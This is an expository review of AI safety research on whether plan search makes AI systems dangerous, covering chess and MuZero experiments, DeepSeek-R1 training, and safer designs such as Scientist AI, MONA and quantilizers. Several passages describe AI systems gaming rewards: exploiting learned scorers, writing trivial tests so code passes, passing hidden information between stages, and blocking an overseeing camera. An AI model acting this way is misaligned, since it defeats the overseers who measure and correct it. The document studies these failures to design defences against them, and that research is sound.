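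Their main theorem sets a minimum on the information that the objective must contain about what the designer wants:

bits ≥ (1/a) × D(v ‖ ε).

Here v is the lowest acceptable performance, ε is roughly what a capable agent would achieve with an arbitrary objective, and a is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed at. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins, one landing heads with probability v and the other with probability ε. If v is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and a is one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which any developer could supply. The requirement becomes impossible to meet only if acceptable outcomes are far rarer or each one is much harder to bring about.

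Marklund and colleagues think realistic cases are like that. They suggest that for a coding agent that runs an electricity grid, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer would need millions or billions of alternatives in case some proved unattainable. But the theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version allows complete generalization within known groups of outcomes but none between groups. People generalize much more widely. Someone who has learned that blackouts are bad doesn't need a separate lesson for each town. The result therefore shows how competence could lead to catastrophe, but not how likely that is.

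### Whether the danger is in the search or in the plans

That theorem doesn't depend on how the agent finds its behaviour. It would apply both to a planner that compares options and to a policy that acts without comparing any, as long as their behaviour maximizes the objective. The harm might therefore come from the plans themselves rather than from the search for them.

The forum post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* makes this case with a thought experiment. Its author, who writes as Raemon, paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. They imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work, with no AI involved yet. In this paraphrase, Wentworth argues that most plans that would work involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values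 are complicated and few plans happen to respect them.

Researchers might build an honest oracle, a system that only answers questions, and ask it for a plan. It would return one from near the top of the list. They could inspect the plan before carrying it out, but they might not recognize what is wrong with it, and they might have to reject many plans before reaching a good one. If the list really looks like this, it makes little difference whether the oracle searched for its answer, imitated an expert or used a learned rule, because a plan that cures cancer by harmful means is dangerous however it was produced.

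Richard Ngo, whose debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky the post was trying to clarify, responded in the comments by replacing curing cancer with beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and, at the extreme, taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it clearly fails for chess. Ngo asked why curing cancer should count as one of the dangerous tasks. People need a lot of initiative to cure diseases, but they evolved to be good at pursuing goals and are poor at many kinds of abstract thought. A machine might therefore do the science with much less initiative.

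One commenter replied that danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it is tied to the real world. Another argued that even chess isn't safe if the oracle looks for the surest possible win, because it might suggest unsettling the opposing grandmaster by asking about his trip to Madrid, where he had an affair. Ngo agreed that systems with more initiative would do better, but he denied that very good performance requires it. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about how well a system can perform without more initiative.

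A simple model shows how the two sources of danger combine. Suppose 1% of the plans that a generator produces are harmful, and that harmful plans are on average two standard deviations more effective because power helps plans succeed. A system that carries out the first plan it generates does harm 1% of the time. If it picks the most effective of 10 plans, it does harm 6 to 7% of the time, and with 1,000 plans, about 65%. Harmful plans are still only 1% of those generated, but the search selects them more often because they are more effective.

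But part of that increase comes from how effective the chosen plan is. In this model, 60% of all plans that are 3.5 standard deviations better than the average harmless plan are harmful, and at 5 standard deviations the share is 97%. A system that reached such plans in a single step, from the same mixture, would be just as dangerous as the search. To be safer, it would have to draw on a mixture in which effective plans are less often harmful. These numbers are invented, and Ngo's objection amounts to doubting that harmful plans have a two-standard-deviation advantage in the tasks people care about. If they had no such advantage, the best of 1,000 plans would be harmful only 1% of the time.

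Avoiding search while a system is running would therefore remove the step that concentrates scoring errors and makes rare harmful plans likely to be chosen, but it would also lose the benefit of selection. In the first table, a system that carried out its first idea would get a plan worth 0 on average, while the best of 10 would be worth 1.1.

Avoiding search when an AI answers would not remove selection from training. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, models trained by reinforcement learning went through the same rise and fall, even though they did not compare candidate answers before responding. If disabling a switch earned more reward in training, a policy could learn to disable it without comparing that with leaving it alone. Imitation learning is less exposed to this problem because it rewards a system for matching what people did, regardless of the results. It is safest while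 the system produces plans that people would have made themselves, but for a disease that nobody has cured, such plans have not yet worked.

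## Whether planning makes AI systems more capable

The first way Christiano saw to avoid the problem was that planning might turn out not to be an effective ingredient of AI systems. Whether it is effective depends on what the planner is compared with. A chess engine that searches will usually beat the same engine with search switched off, but its owner may care more about whether it beats a larger network that doesn't search and costs the same to build and run. Search may also help only on unfamiliar problems. Or it may help only during training, in which case developers could leave it out of the finished product, though the product's abilities would still come from planning.

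### Chess with the search taken out

Board games give the cleanest measurements, because researchers can remove the search and leave everything else unchanged. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models, to rate chess moves. The program built on it rates each legal move once and plays the highest-rated one. This program is one of the borderline cases in the table of eight systems.

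The researchers entered it in a tournament against established engines, in which each pair played 400 games. They measured strength in Elo points, a scale on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

| Engine | Network rates the moves | Network rates the position after each move | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
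| New 270-million-parameter network | 2299 | – | – |
| Stockfish 16 | – | – | 2711 to 2935 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, and its network for choosing moves plays about as well as the new network. Adding a tree search with 400 simulated continuations raises Leela's rating by 566 Elo points, so it should score about 96% against its own network playing without search. AlphaZero gains even more from search. In chess, then, a network plays much better when it can search at run time.

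The network without search is still strong by human standards. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess, though only 2299 there against other programs. It also had some help from Stockfish, a conventional engine. In clearly winning positions, the network gave several moves the same top score, and since it had no plan that carried over from one move to the next, it could switch between different ways of winning until it made a mistake. A player who searches for a checkmate and then follows it through doesn't have this problem. To prevent such mistakes, Ruoss and colleagues had the program play Stockfish's choice when the network's five best moves all scored above 99%.

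Most of what the network learned also came from Stockfish. It was trained on 15.3 billion ratings that Stockfish had produced by searching for up to 50 milliseconds per move, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The network learned to approximate the outcome of a search in one pass. It did not simply memorize the ratings, since almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in its training data. But it remained 412 points below Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether a larger network would close the gap. They also thought the method was unlikely to produce a network much stronger than the engine that supplies the ratings.

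How much the network can learn from Stockfish depends on which of the engine's outputs it is trained on. In tests with a smaller version, a network trained only on Stockfish's preferred moves solved 65.7% of chess puzzles, while one trained on its ratings of all the legal moves solved 83.3%. Most of the difference came from the number of examples, since each position supplies one preferred move but about 30 ratings. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older language model that learned chess from text without engine ratings, solved 66.5% of a larger set of puzzles and had a Lichess rating of 1755 against programs. Chess was never its main task, so these results are a poor estimate of what pure imitation could achieve, but they are far below grandmaster level.

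### Paying for the search in training

If a network can learn the results of a search, developers can choose whether to spend computation on training or on searching at run time. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method and had them play with searches of different sizes. On a nine-by-nine board, a network trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much at run time. At that rate, about 34 times as much training computation would make up for removing a 64-node search entirely.

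Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the system will play, because training happens once, while run-time search happens at every move. Jones had expected improving play to take much less computation at run time than in training. Run-time search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it across all of them. But training in these experiments also used a 64-node search at every move, so the trade was between searching during training and searching during play. Nobody has shown that the same exchange rate holds outside Hex.

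Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the time. Christiano had pointed out to Jones a simple contest that gives the same result. In this pure form of best-of-n, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 2n numbers and the other draws n, each of the 3n numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with 2n draws wins two thirds of the time. Jones acknowledged that the similarity could be a coincidence, but it suggests that skill at Hex might amount to having more strategies to pick from.

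Experiments on MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, show more precisely where search helps. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. They could switch search on or off in three places: when MuZero chose moves during training, when it computed the targets its network learned to match, and when it chose moves in the final test. They scaled scores so that an untrained network got 0 and the full system got 100.

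| Where MuZero searches | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step of look-ahead, for training targets only | 46.7 |
| Full search for training targets | 68.5 |
| Full search for choosing moves in training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and in the final test | 100 |

A network trained with search kept about nine tenths of the full system's performance when it acted without search. Performance barely dropped on most tasks, but it fell more on Go and on a task in which a two-jointed arm has to swing itself upright. Searching only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, the two tasks that people would expect to need the most planning.

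In one experiment, Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search, which mostly follows moves that the network already favours, with a breadth-first search, which tries every move in turn. Performance collapsed, even when an exact simulator took the place of the learned world model. The researchers suspected that the network's ratings were least accurate for moves it rarely made, which the new search also examined. This is another example of the optimizer's curse, and it supports Turner's preference for closing off much of the space of plans. It also means that more search doesn't always make a system more capable, even well before anything dangerous happens.

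### What extra attempts add to a language model

Language models choose among far more actions than a board game allows, and most of their tasks have no rule for judging success. Mathematics is an exception, which is why much of the evidence comes from it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct answers and for keeping to a required format. Its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy further, to 86.7%.

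That last step selects among candidates using sixteen times the compute, without predicting anything or judging quality. It works because correct solutions all end in the same number, while wrong ones tend to end in many different numbers. Business plans would have no common answer to count, so the system would need a scorer.

The larger gain came from training, but the training also compared candidates. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm gave each answer an "advantage",

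A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If one answer in the group is correct and the format rewards are equal, the correct answer gets an advantage of almost +4 and each of the others about −0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the network to make answers with positive advantages more likely. Over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, this came to about 5.3 million answers. The finished model can respond with a single attempt, but it has moved towards the kind of attempt that repeatedly came out ahead.

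Although DeepSeek left out a programmed search, R1-Zero also learned to do some searching in its written reasoning. This reasoning became longer during training, and within a single answer R1-Zero would check its work, go back and try alternative approaches, which DeepSeek had not taught it to do. When the developers doubled the maximum length of an answer late in training, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, both the length of its reasoning and its accuracy jumped.

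DeepSeek kept learned scorers out of the training on mathematics and code because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. General helpfulness has no exact check, so DeepSeek had to use a learned scorer for it. It did so for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training R1, the released model, because it had found that longer use could teach the model to exploit that scorer too. This is the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, and it limits how effective selection can be. Selection can keep improving answers for much longer in mathematics than in advice on running a company.

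### Tree search over text, and search over programs

Sampling complete answers is an inefficient way to search. Suppose a solution takes 20 correct steps in a row and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. A complete attempt then succeeds once in 10^20 tries on average. If something could check each step before the model went on, the model would need an average of ten tries per step, or 200 in total. Tree search tries to gain this efficiency, but its success depends on how accurately it can check each step.

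DeepSeek tried to train a language model using tree search but gave up. Its researchers divided answers into parts and used the search, guided by a learned scorer, to find good solutions from which both the model and the scorer could learn. Because text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess game, they had to limit how many continuations the search explored at each point, and it then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. Training a scorer to judge partial answers also proved hard. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that tree search could still help at run time alongside a scorer trained beforehand, but that using it to improve the model repeatedly, as AlphaZero does, remains an unsolved problem.

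Later in the same year, *DeepSearch* (2025) reported some success with search in training. It added tree search to the reinforcement learning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to help the model find solutions after ordinary training had stopped making progress. The model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics tests, a record for its size at the time, and needed 5.7 times fewer GPU-hours than training for longer. The approach may therefore still be viable despite DeepSeek's failure, but a result from such a small model doesn't show that it would be worthwhile for frontier models.

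Published research on language-model agents has mostly focused on topics other than search. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, sorted 1,547 papers on long tasks by their main topic. They put 182 under planning, of which 162 were about breaking a task into parts, 11 about world models and only 9 about search, which they describe as the planning method that uses the most compute. One person did the sorting, largely with keyword rules, and the collection leaves out companies' unpublished engineering work. The count indicates how much researchers study search, which is only weak evidence of how well it works.

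Search over programs has done much better, because a computer can run each candidate and measure the result. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, presented in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to code within an evolutionary loop. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which Google says recovers an average of 0.7% of its computing capacity. In DeepMind's own tests, AlphaEvolve did worse without the evolutionary loop, so the language models' proposals were not enough by themselves.

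Of the two, only the search for the data-centre rule was plan search, because its candidates were strategies for acting, which the developers tested in a simulation. A developer who gave up plan search would have to distinguish between two uses of the same program.

### Whether written reasoning looks ahead

A model that weighs alternatives in writing may not need a separate search, provided its reasoning takes the future into account. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that ordinary step-by-step reasoning doesn't. They describe it as a greedy policy, which takes whatever looks best at each step. They prove that for any fixed way of rating the next step, there is some environment in which following the ratings yields no reward while another route yields an arbitrarily large one. For example, a rule that prefers well-lit corridors fails in a building whose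 exit is at the end of a dark one. In some such environments, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best route.

The proof concerns ratings that have not been fitted to the environment. The chess network is greedy in this sense, since it always plays the top-rated move, but each rating estimates the chance of winning the whole game. If those estimates were perfect, greedy choice would be perfect too. The theorem therefore does not settle how accurately a model can learn to rate the next step.

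The experiments by Wang and colleagues are more informative. They had language models answer questions by moving through a network of facts, from one person or place to the next, and changed only how the models chose their steps. On the hardest of three sets of questions, models that chose one step at a time averaged 59.8% accuracy. Keeping several partial paths open raised this to 63.3%, and a short look-ahead to 66.5%. The researchers' own method, FLARE, reached 71.8%. It runs a tree search three steps deep, has a language model compare the simulated paths, takes one step and plans again.

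The tests also included traps, first steps that looked attractive but led to bad regions of the network. Models that chose one step at a time took 55.6% of the traps, and FLARE took 17.8%. After a first mistake, the one-step models recovered in 5.4% of cases and FLARE in 29.7%. Keeping more paths open without looking ahead raised the share of traps taken to 71.9%, because a wider search doesn't help if its ratings ignore later consequences.

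These tests suited the planner, because every network of facts was certain to contain a route to the answer and the models were mainly Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which date from 2024. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, a model that alternated between reasoning and acting succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But a policy that Wang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%. Training therefore provided nearly all the improvement that search provided at run time, much as in Hex.

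Planning ahead can also save computation. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment with data tasks that require a series of tool calls. Some agents reasoned afresh before every action, while others made a complete plan and revised it only when necessary. The agents that planned ahead were just as accurate and used a third to half as many tokens. The tasks were well defined, however, and a complete plan is less useful when the environment keeps changing.

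### Imitation or reinforcement learning

If language models got most of their abilities by copying people, developers might keep most of those abilities without any planning beyond what human texts already contain. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, argues that most of the abilities still come from this copying. He doesn't deny that reinforcement learning helps, and he expects companies to use more and more of it.

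Byrnes first argues that reinforcement learning gives a model much less information than imitation does. In imitation, every token of a text corrects the model, whereas a long attempt in reinforcement learning may reveal only whether the final answer was right. He estimates that even if reinforcement learning took half of the training computation, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. He also points out that models' written reasoning is still fairly readable. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the answer, so enough of it should make the reasoning drift away from human language. Companies also still pay for human-written training data, which he thinks includes experts' accounts of how they solved problems.

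AlphaZero is his example of a system that learns mostly through reinforcement learning. Within 72 hours of training, it surpassed everything players had worked out about chess and Go over centuries. In his view, language models absorb existing human knowledge and then get some adjustment at the end of training. He applies this even to their recent results on open mathematical problems, which mathematicians can generally follow using concepts they already have.

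Commenters on the post objected that information differs in value. Knowing what a certain bakery is famous for takes up space in a model but hardly matters, while a small improvement in its general method of reasoning might have large effects. Another commenter asked why companies would use perhaps a fifth of their computation on something so inefficient. Byrnes answered that the small change makes models much better at what companies care about, and that the only way to get it with less computation is to imitate another model that already has it, which doesn't help a company that wants to build the best model.

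Researchers at NVIDIA claimed that reinforcement learning can find solutions entirely absent from the original model. Byrnes doubted it, and gave the example of a problem that takes 20 correct steps. If training raises the chance of getting each step right from 10% to 95%, the model goes from almost never solving the problem to solving it 36% of the time. Byrnes wouldn't call that a new way of solving it, but the distinction matters little for effectiveness, since a customer who needs the solution would hardly care whether the method was new.

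*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the original models nearly always did better when each model had many attempts and only its best one counted. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly helps models reach, in fewer attempts, good answers that one could otherwise find by sampling and checking. It would then be a substitute for search, though it again requires more computation during training. Byrnes cautions that the papers he relies on for similar conclusions tested older models and training methods.

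Reinforcement learning has grown in importance. In 2016, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, compared machine learning to a cake, with learning by prediction as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture on how developers train language models, finds that the comparison still holds, but adds that reinforcement learning may have become a larger part of the computation for agents.

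Imitation and reinforcement learning are also becoming hard to separate. *RL in Name Only?* argues that the usual way of applying reinforcement learning to language models simplifies the problem so much that reinforcement learning's special methods aren't really needed. When DeepSeek trained R1, it had the model produce many answers, kept the good ones and trained the model to imitate them. Even if Byrnes is right that most of a model's capability comes from imitation, a growing share of what models imitate may come from this kind of search.

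### LeCun's case for planning with a world model

LeCun thinks that systems of this kind lack something essential. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a machine that learns a world model by prediction and then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted result has the lowest cost. This is full plan search, with the cost used to score plans. He argues that a system that can predict the results of its actions can handle a new situation without having to learn by trial and error. If he is right, AI built without plan search will not reach human-level abilities.

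Some evidence from robotics supports this. V-JEPA 2, a world model that LeCun and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, needed less than 62 hours of robot video after its general training. It could then control robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of this video, picking up and placing objects by planning towards a picture of the goal. The tasks were short and simple.

Hamrick and colleagues tested the claim about new situations directly, on a small scale, in their MuZero experiments. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man and then tested them in new ones. Searching with the learned world model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but beyond that prediction errors built up and performance fell sharply. Searching with an exact simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but agents still performed far worse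 than they would have after training on the new mazes. Search did not make up for ratings that failed to carry over to new mazes, and the researchers could not see why a world model would be needed if they did.

Those networks were small, and LeCun could answer that their world models were poor. Poor world models are still common. Chen and colleagues report that newer models' predictions also drift over long sequences of imagined steps, although fitting a model to the environment's actual rules recovers much of the benefit. LeCun's case depends on world models becoming much better, which may well happen, but no one has measured it.

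### What is left of "planning is not effective"

Comparing alternatives makes AI systems better at chess, mathematics and programming, in some cases much better, so the broad claim that planning adds no capability is wrong. The advantage is greatest where a program can check the result with little computation. Companies can also make money in these areas, so giving up planning would hurt developers financially.

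The claim that AI systems can do without planning is easier to defend if it covers only run time. On tasks that training has covered well, a policy can often do nearly as well as a planner, and more training can make up some of the difference. Go and chess are exceptions, and there is too little evidence to say whether the claim holds on unfamiliar tasks. It is also reasonable to claim that programmed tree search has so far added little to general-purpose language models. Better ways of scoring partial work could change that, and the claim doesn't extend to simpler methods, such as taking the most common of 16 answers.

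The evidence doesn't support the claim that developers could also leave planning out of training. The chess network learned from an engine that searched, MuZero lost about half its score when it trained with only one step of look-ahead, and R1-Zero became good at mathematics through training that compared millions of its attempts. Training systems to imitate people avoids this, but nobody has shown how capable they would become without the later stages of training.

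A developer following the proposal could therefore remove explicit search from many products with a tolerable loss of performance. To keep up, the developer would train the model more heavily on results, and this kind of training led R1-Zero to try out alternatives in its own reasoning. Explicit search may be unnecessary only in systems that have learned to do some of the planning themselves.

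## Designs that replace or limit the search

A developer who removes explicit search needs another source of good plans, and Christiano's argument assumes that nobody knows a safe one. Researchers have suggested several candidates. Some don't compare plans, while others do but limit how strongly the system may select among them or what it may aim for. Each design involves a tradeoff, and each can reintroduce selection by score in some form.

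### Imitating people

Pure imitation learning never rewards a system for results. A perfect imitator would produce each plan exactly as often as people do in the same situation. Nothing scores the plans, so being able to fool a scorer doesn't make a plan more likely.

A model that imitates people still benefits from planning they have already done. A hospital may keep two surgeons on call on New Year's Eve because somebody once thought through what would happen with only one. A model that has learned from many hospital rotas will also schedule two, without comparing the alternatives. But a model trained on texts that compare options learns to write out alternatives and weigh them, and may learn to do some of this inside the network.

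A model that imitates people makes plans only about as good as theirs, though it can do better than a single person by leaving out individual mistakes. Suppose that at each step of a ten-step task, 60% of experts do the right thing and the rest make a variety of different mistakes. An expert with a 60% chance of being right at each step gets through all ten only 0.6% of the time, and so does a model that samples from the experts' behaviour. A model that always takes the most common action gets all ten right, but this works only where the right action is already the most common one.

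A user who wants something better than the usual plan can ask for one that succeeded. Developers can make this easier by labelling the plans in the training data by how well they turned out and then requesting a plan with the label "excellent". By Bayes' rule, the model should then output plans with probability

P(plan | excellent) = P(plan) × P(excellent | plan) / P(excellent).

The factor P(excellent | plan) works as a score. If one plan in 1,000 is labeled excellent, asking for an excellent plan has the same effect as drawing plans until one has that label, which takes 1,000 draws on average. If people label plans based on how they look, misleading plans will be more common among the answers than in the original data.

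Developers can also select plans between rounds of training. Suppose they have a model write plans, keep the best-rated tenth, train the model to imitate those, and repeat. After six rounds, the model produces plans that would originally have ranked in the top millionth, even though it was trained only by imitation. So a developer who relies on imitation for safety has to control where the examples come from as well as the training method.

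### A scientist that does not act

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals in it. Its world model would propose theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the proposal as a bet that this architecture will reduce the risk of deception and power-seeking by directing growing capability into theories, predictions and well-calibrated uncertainty.

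In the long-term version, Bengio and colleagues would train both parts from scratch to approximate Bayesian reasoning. The probability of an answer is then an average over theories:

P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data).

For example, suppose a theory with a weight of 0.7 gives a bridge a 99% chance of surviving a flood, and a rival theory with a weight of 0.3 gives it 60%. The system should answer 87%, the weighted average. Averaging across theories gives some protection against the optimizer's curse, since a plan that looks good only because of a mistake in one theory will score lower under the others. The developers might find and weight the theories using generative flow networks, a training method that samples candidates in proportion to their weight instead of looking for the single best one.

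Scientist AI would keep the part of planning that predicts results and leave the choice of action to people. This suits research and medicine, where someone has time to consider the answer. It is much less suited to robots and trading systems, which have to act faster than a person can decide.

The Scientist AI's safety also depends on what people ask it. A doctor might ask how likely a certain vaccination schedule is to stop an outbreak within six months. The answer is a prediction, but it can also be used to score the schedule. A programmer could write a short script that generates 1,000 schedules, submits the same question about each, and selects the one with the highest probability. Together, the script and the Scientist AI would be performing a full plan search, although neither does so alone.

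If the doctor asks which schedule would work best, no script is needed, because the inference machine has to search through schedules itself to answer accurately. The designers could have the system treat this as a question about what experts would recommend, but the answer would then have the limits of imitating experts. They could also have the system refuse such questions, but a persistent user can ask about many plans one at a time instead.

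Bengio and colleagues suggest having one Scientist AI generate candidate experiments and a more powerful one assess their safety. They also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for systems that do act. A guardrail that only rejects dangerous plans selects less strongly than a scorer that picks the best plan. Suppose 1% of candidates are harmful and the guardrail misses one harmful candidate in 1,000. About one in 100,000 of the plans that pass is then harmful. If a developer picks the most effective of 1,000 plans that passed, the chance that it is harmful is at most about 1%, since that is roughly the chance that any of the 1,000 is harmful. This calculation assumes that the generator hasn't learned what gets past the guardrail. If it has, harmful plans could be much more common among those that pass.

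The theory paper *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a guardrail of this kind cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. It also argues that if the guardrail were as intelligent as the AI it oversees, there would be little reason to use that AI.

*AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that would design devices by following established engineering practice. The system would discuss a device's requirements with the user and try to prove that the device is safe enough in the world. People would check the proof without using AI, and if it passed, they could certify the device for certain uses.

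Requiring proof that a design is safe sets a fixed standard, which is safer than choosing the design with the highest score. But the proof applies only to what the world model contains. If the model leaves out how a certain valve corrodes, a valid proof can still show that a design relying on that valve is safe. Searching through many designs would make this error more likely if designs are easier to prove safe when the model omits their hazards. Neither the theory paper nor the Engineer AI proposal tests a working Scientist AI, so its ability to match ordinary language models remains a conjecture.

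### Approving each step in advance

Reinforcement learning normally gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it. If an early action makes a later reward possible, training makes that action more likely, so a system can learn long schemes that nobody intended. In January 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a method that removes credit for later rewards.

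Ordinary training strengthens an action at time t according to the total reward from then on,

r(t) + r(t+1) + r(t+2) + …

MONA uses only

r(t) + A(t),

where A(t) is an overseer's rating of how promising the action is. The overseer may think as many steps ahead as they like, but has to give the rating without waiting to see what the action leads to. The foresight therefore comes from the overseer, and training cannot discover a scheme merely because it pays off later.

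A programming system might first write tests and then write code to pass them. It can write thorough tests, which its code passes half the time, or trivial ones, which its code always passes. An overseer who sees only part of the difference might rate the thorough tests 0.6 and the trivial ones 0.4. If ordinary training adds these ratings to a reward of 1 for passing the tests, thorough tests earn an average of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and trivial tests earn 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so the system learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the code's later success doesn't count towards the reward for the tests. Thorough tests then earn 0.6 and trivial ones 0.4, so the system learns to write thorough tests. This works even if the overseer doesn't discover the trick, as long as they don't prefer the trivial tests.

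Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. The first was a programming task of this kind. In the second, a language model handled loan applications in two stages and could get more reward by passing along hidden information that the second stage was not supposed to have. In the third, a simulated agent pushed boxes into a hole on a small board, and a camera was meant to stop it after the first box. The agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push in more. In each setting, ordinary reinforcement learning led to the trick, and MONA prevented it without using any information that ordinary training lacked.

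A system that doesn't use the trick will earn less of the measured reward, as intended. But it will also miss reward it should have earned when an overseer doesn't recognize a good step. In AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professional commentators at first suspected that its 37th move was a mistake. If they had been the overseers, they would have rated the move low, and AlphaGo's eventual win could not have corrected the rating. MONA therefore limits a system to steps whose value somebody can see in advance. This still allows more than imitation does, since people can often recognize a good idea that they would not have had themselves.

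The approval is also a score, and training still pushes the system towards whatever gets a high one. If a trained model gives the ratings, the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured can happen within a single step. A single step may also be a long report, so Turner's worry about large action spaces applies here too. MONA was designed to prevent schemes that extend over several steps, and it does not address a single report that misleads its reader.

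Outcomes can also affect training through the overseer. If overseers begin to rate steps by how well similar steps turned out, a scheme that succeeds undetected will lead them to rate its steps more highly. MONA's training rule also doesn't stop a trained model from comparing plans before it acts. MONA limits planning by restricting which plans training rewards, but it doesn't replace planning.

### Drawing from the top fraction

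In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed limiting the search directly, with a design called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a distribution of plans that people trust, such as the plans competent people would come up with. It ranks these plans by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1, the quantilizer only imitates the trusted distribution. As q approaches 0, it comes closer to picking the highest-scoring plan.

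Taylor's design comes with a guarantee. Let ε be the share of the trusted distribution that would be catastrophic. The quantilizer never picks a plan outside the top fraction, and it multiplies the probability of each plan inside it by 1/q. In the worst case, every catastrophic plan scores high enough to be in the top fraction. Their combined probability is then ε × 1/q, so

P(catastrophe) ≤ ε/q.

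If one plan in 10,000 is catastrophic and q is 1%, the risk is at most 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. This bound doesn't depend on the scorer, so even plans that it rates far too highly can become at most 100 times as likely as they were.

Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher average score. To keep the guarantee no matter which plans turn out to be catastrophic, a rule must not raise any plan's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. Under that limit, a rule gets the highest average score by moving all the probability to the top fraction.

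With the earlier scorer that breaks down on one plan in 1,000, a quantilizer with q at 1% gets an average true value of about 1.7, compared with 0.8 for the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans. It does better because plans with broken scores make up only about a tenth of the top 1%, however large the pool is. With normally distributed errors, the quantilizer does worse, getting about 1.9 compared with 2.3 for the highest-scoring of 1,000.

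Ordinary best-of-n has a similar guarantee if its candidates come from a trusted source. If each candidate has at most an ε chance of being catastrophic, the chance that n candidates include a catastrophic one is at most nε. In the discussion of Turner's essays, one commenter described a design in which a learned generator produces 10,000 candidate histories and the agent picks the one with the highest utility. The commenter put this at about 14 bits of selection (log₂ 10,000 is 13.3) and suggested that the scheme is safe if fooling the system takes more bits than that, though nobody knew how many it takes.

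#### Choosing the distribution

The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted distribution, and ε is hard to measure. A tester would have to examine about 30,000 plans and find no catastrophic ones to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 is catastrophic. The tester would also have to be able to recognize a catastrophic plan by examining it. If the plans come from a model trained to imitate people, the model may also make mistakes that no person would make.

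When harmful plans are fairly common in the distribution, the guarantee is very weak, and drawing at random can't make up for them. In the earlier model, where 1% of plans were harmful but more effective than the rest, the bound on the risk is 100% with q at 1%, and the actual risk is about 32%. With q at 10%, the bound is 10% and the actual risk is about 7.5%.

A quantilizer can make good plans, like catastrophic ones, at most 1/q times as likely as they are among human plans. If one human plan in a billion would cure a certain cancer, a quantilizer with q at 1% will find a cure at most once in ten million attempts. Making the cure likely would take a q of about one in a billion, and the guarantee against catastrophe would then be worthless unless catastrophic plans were rarer still. Quantilizers are therefore useful mainly for tasks that people sometimes do well already.

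#### Repeated use

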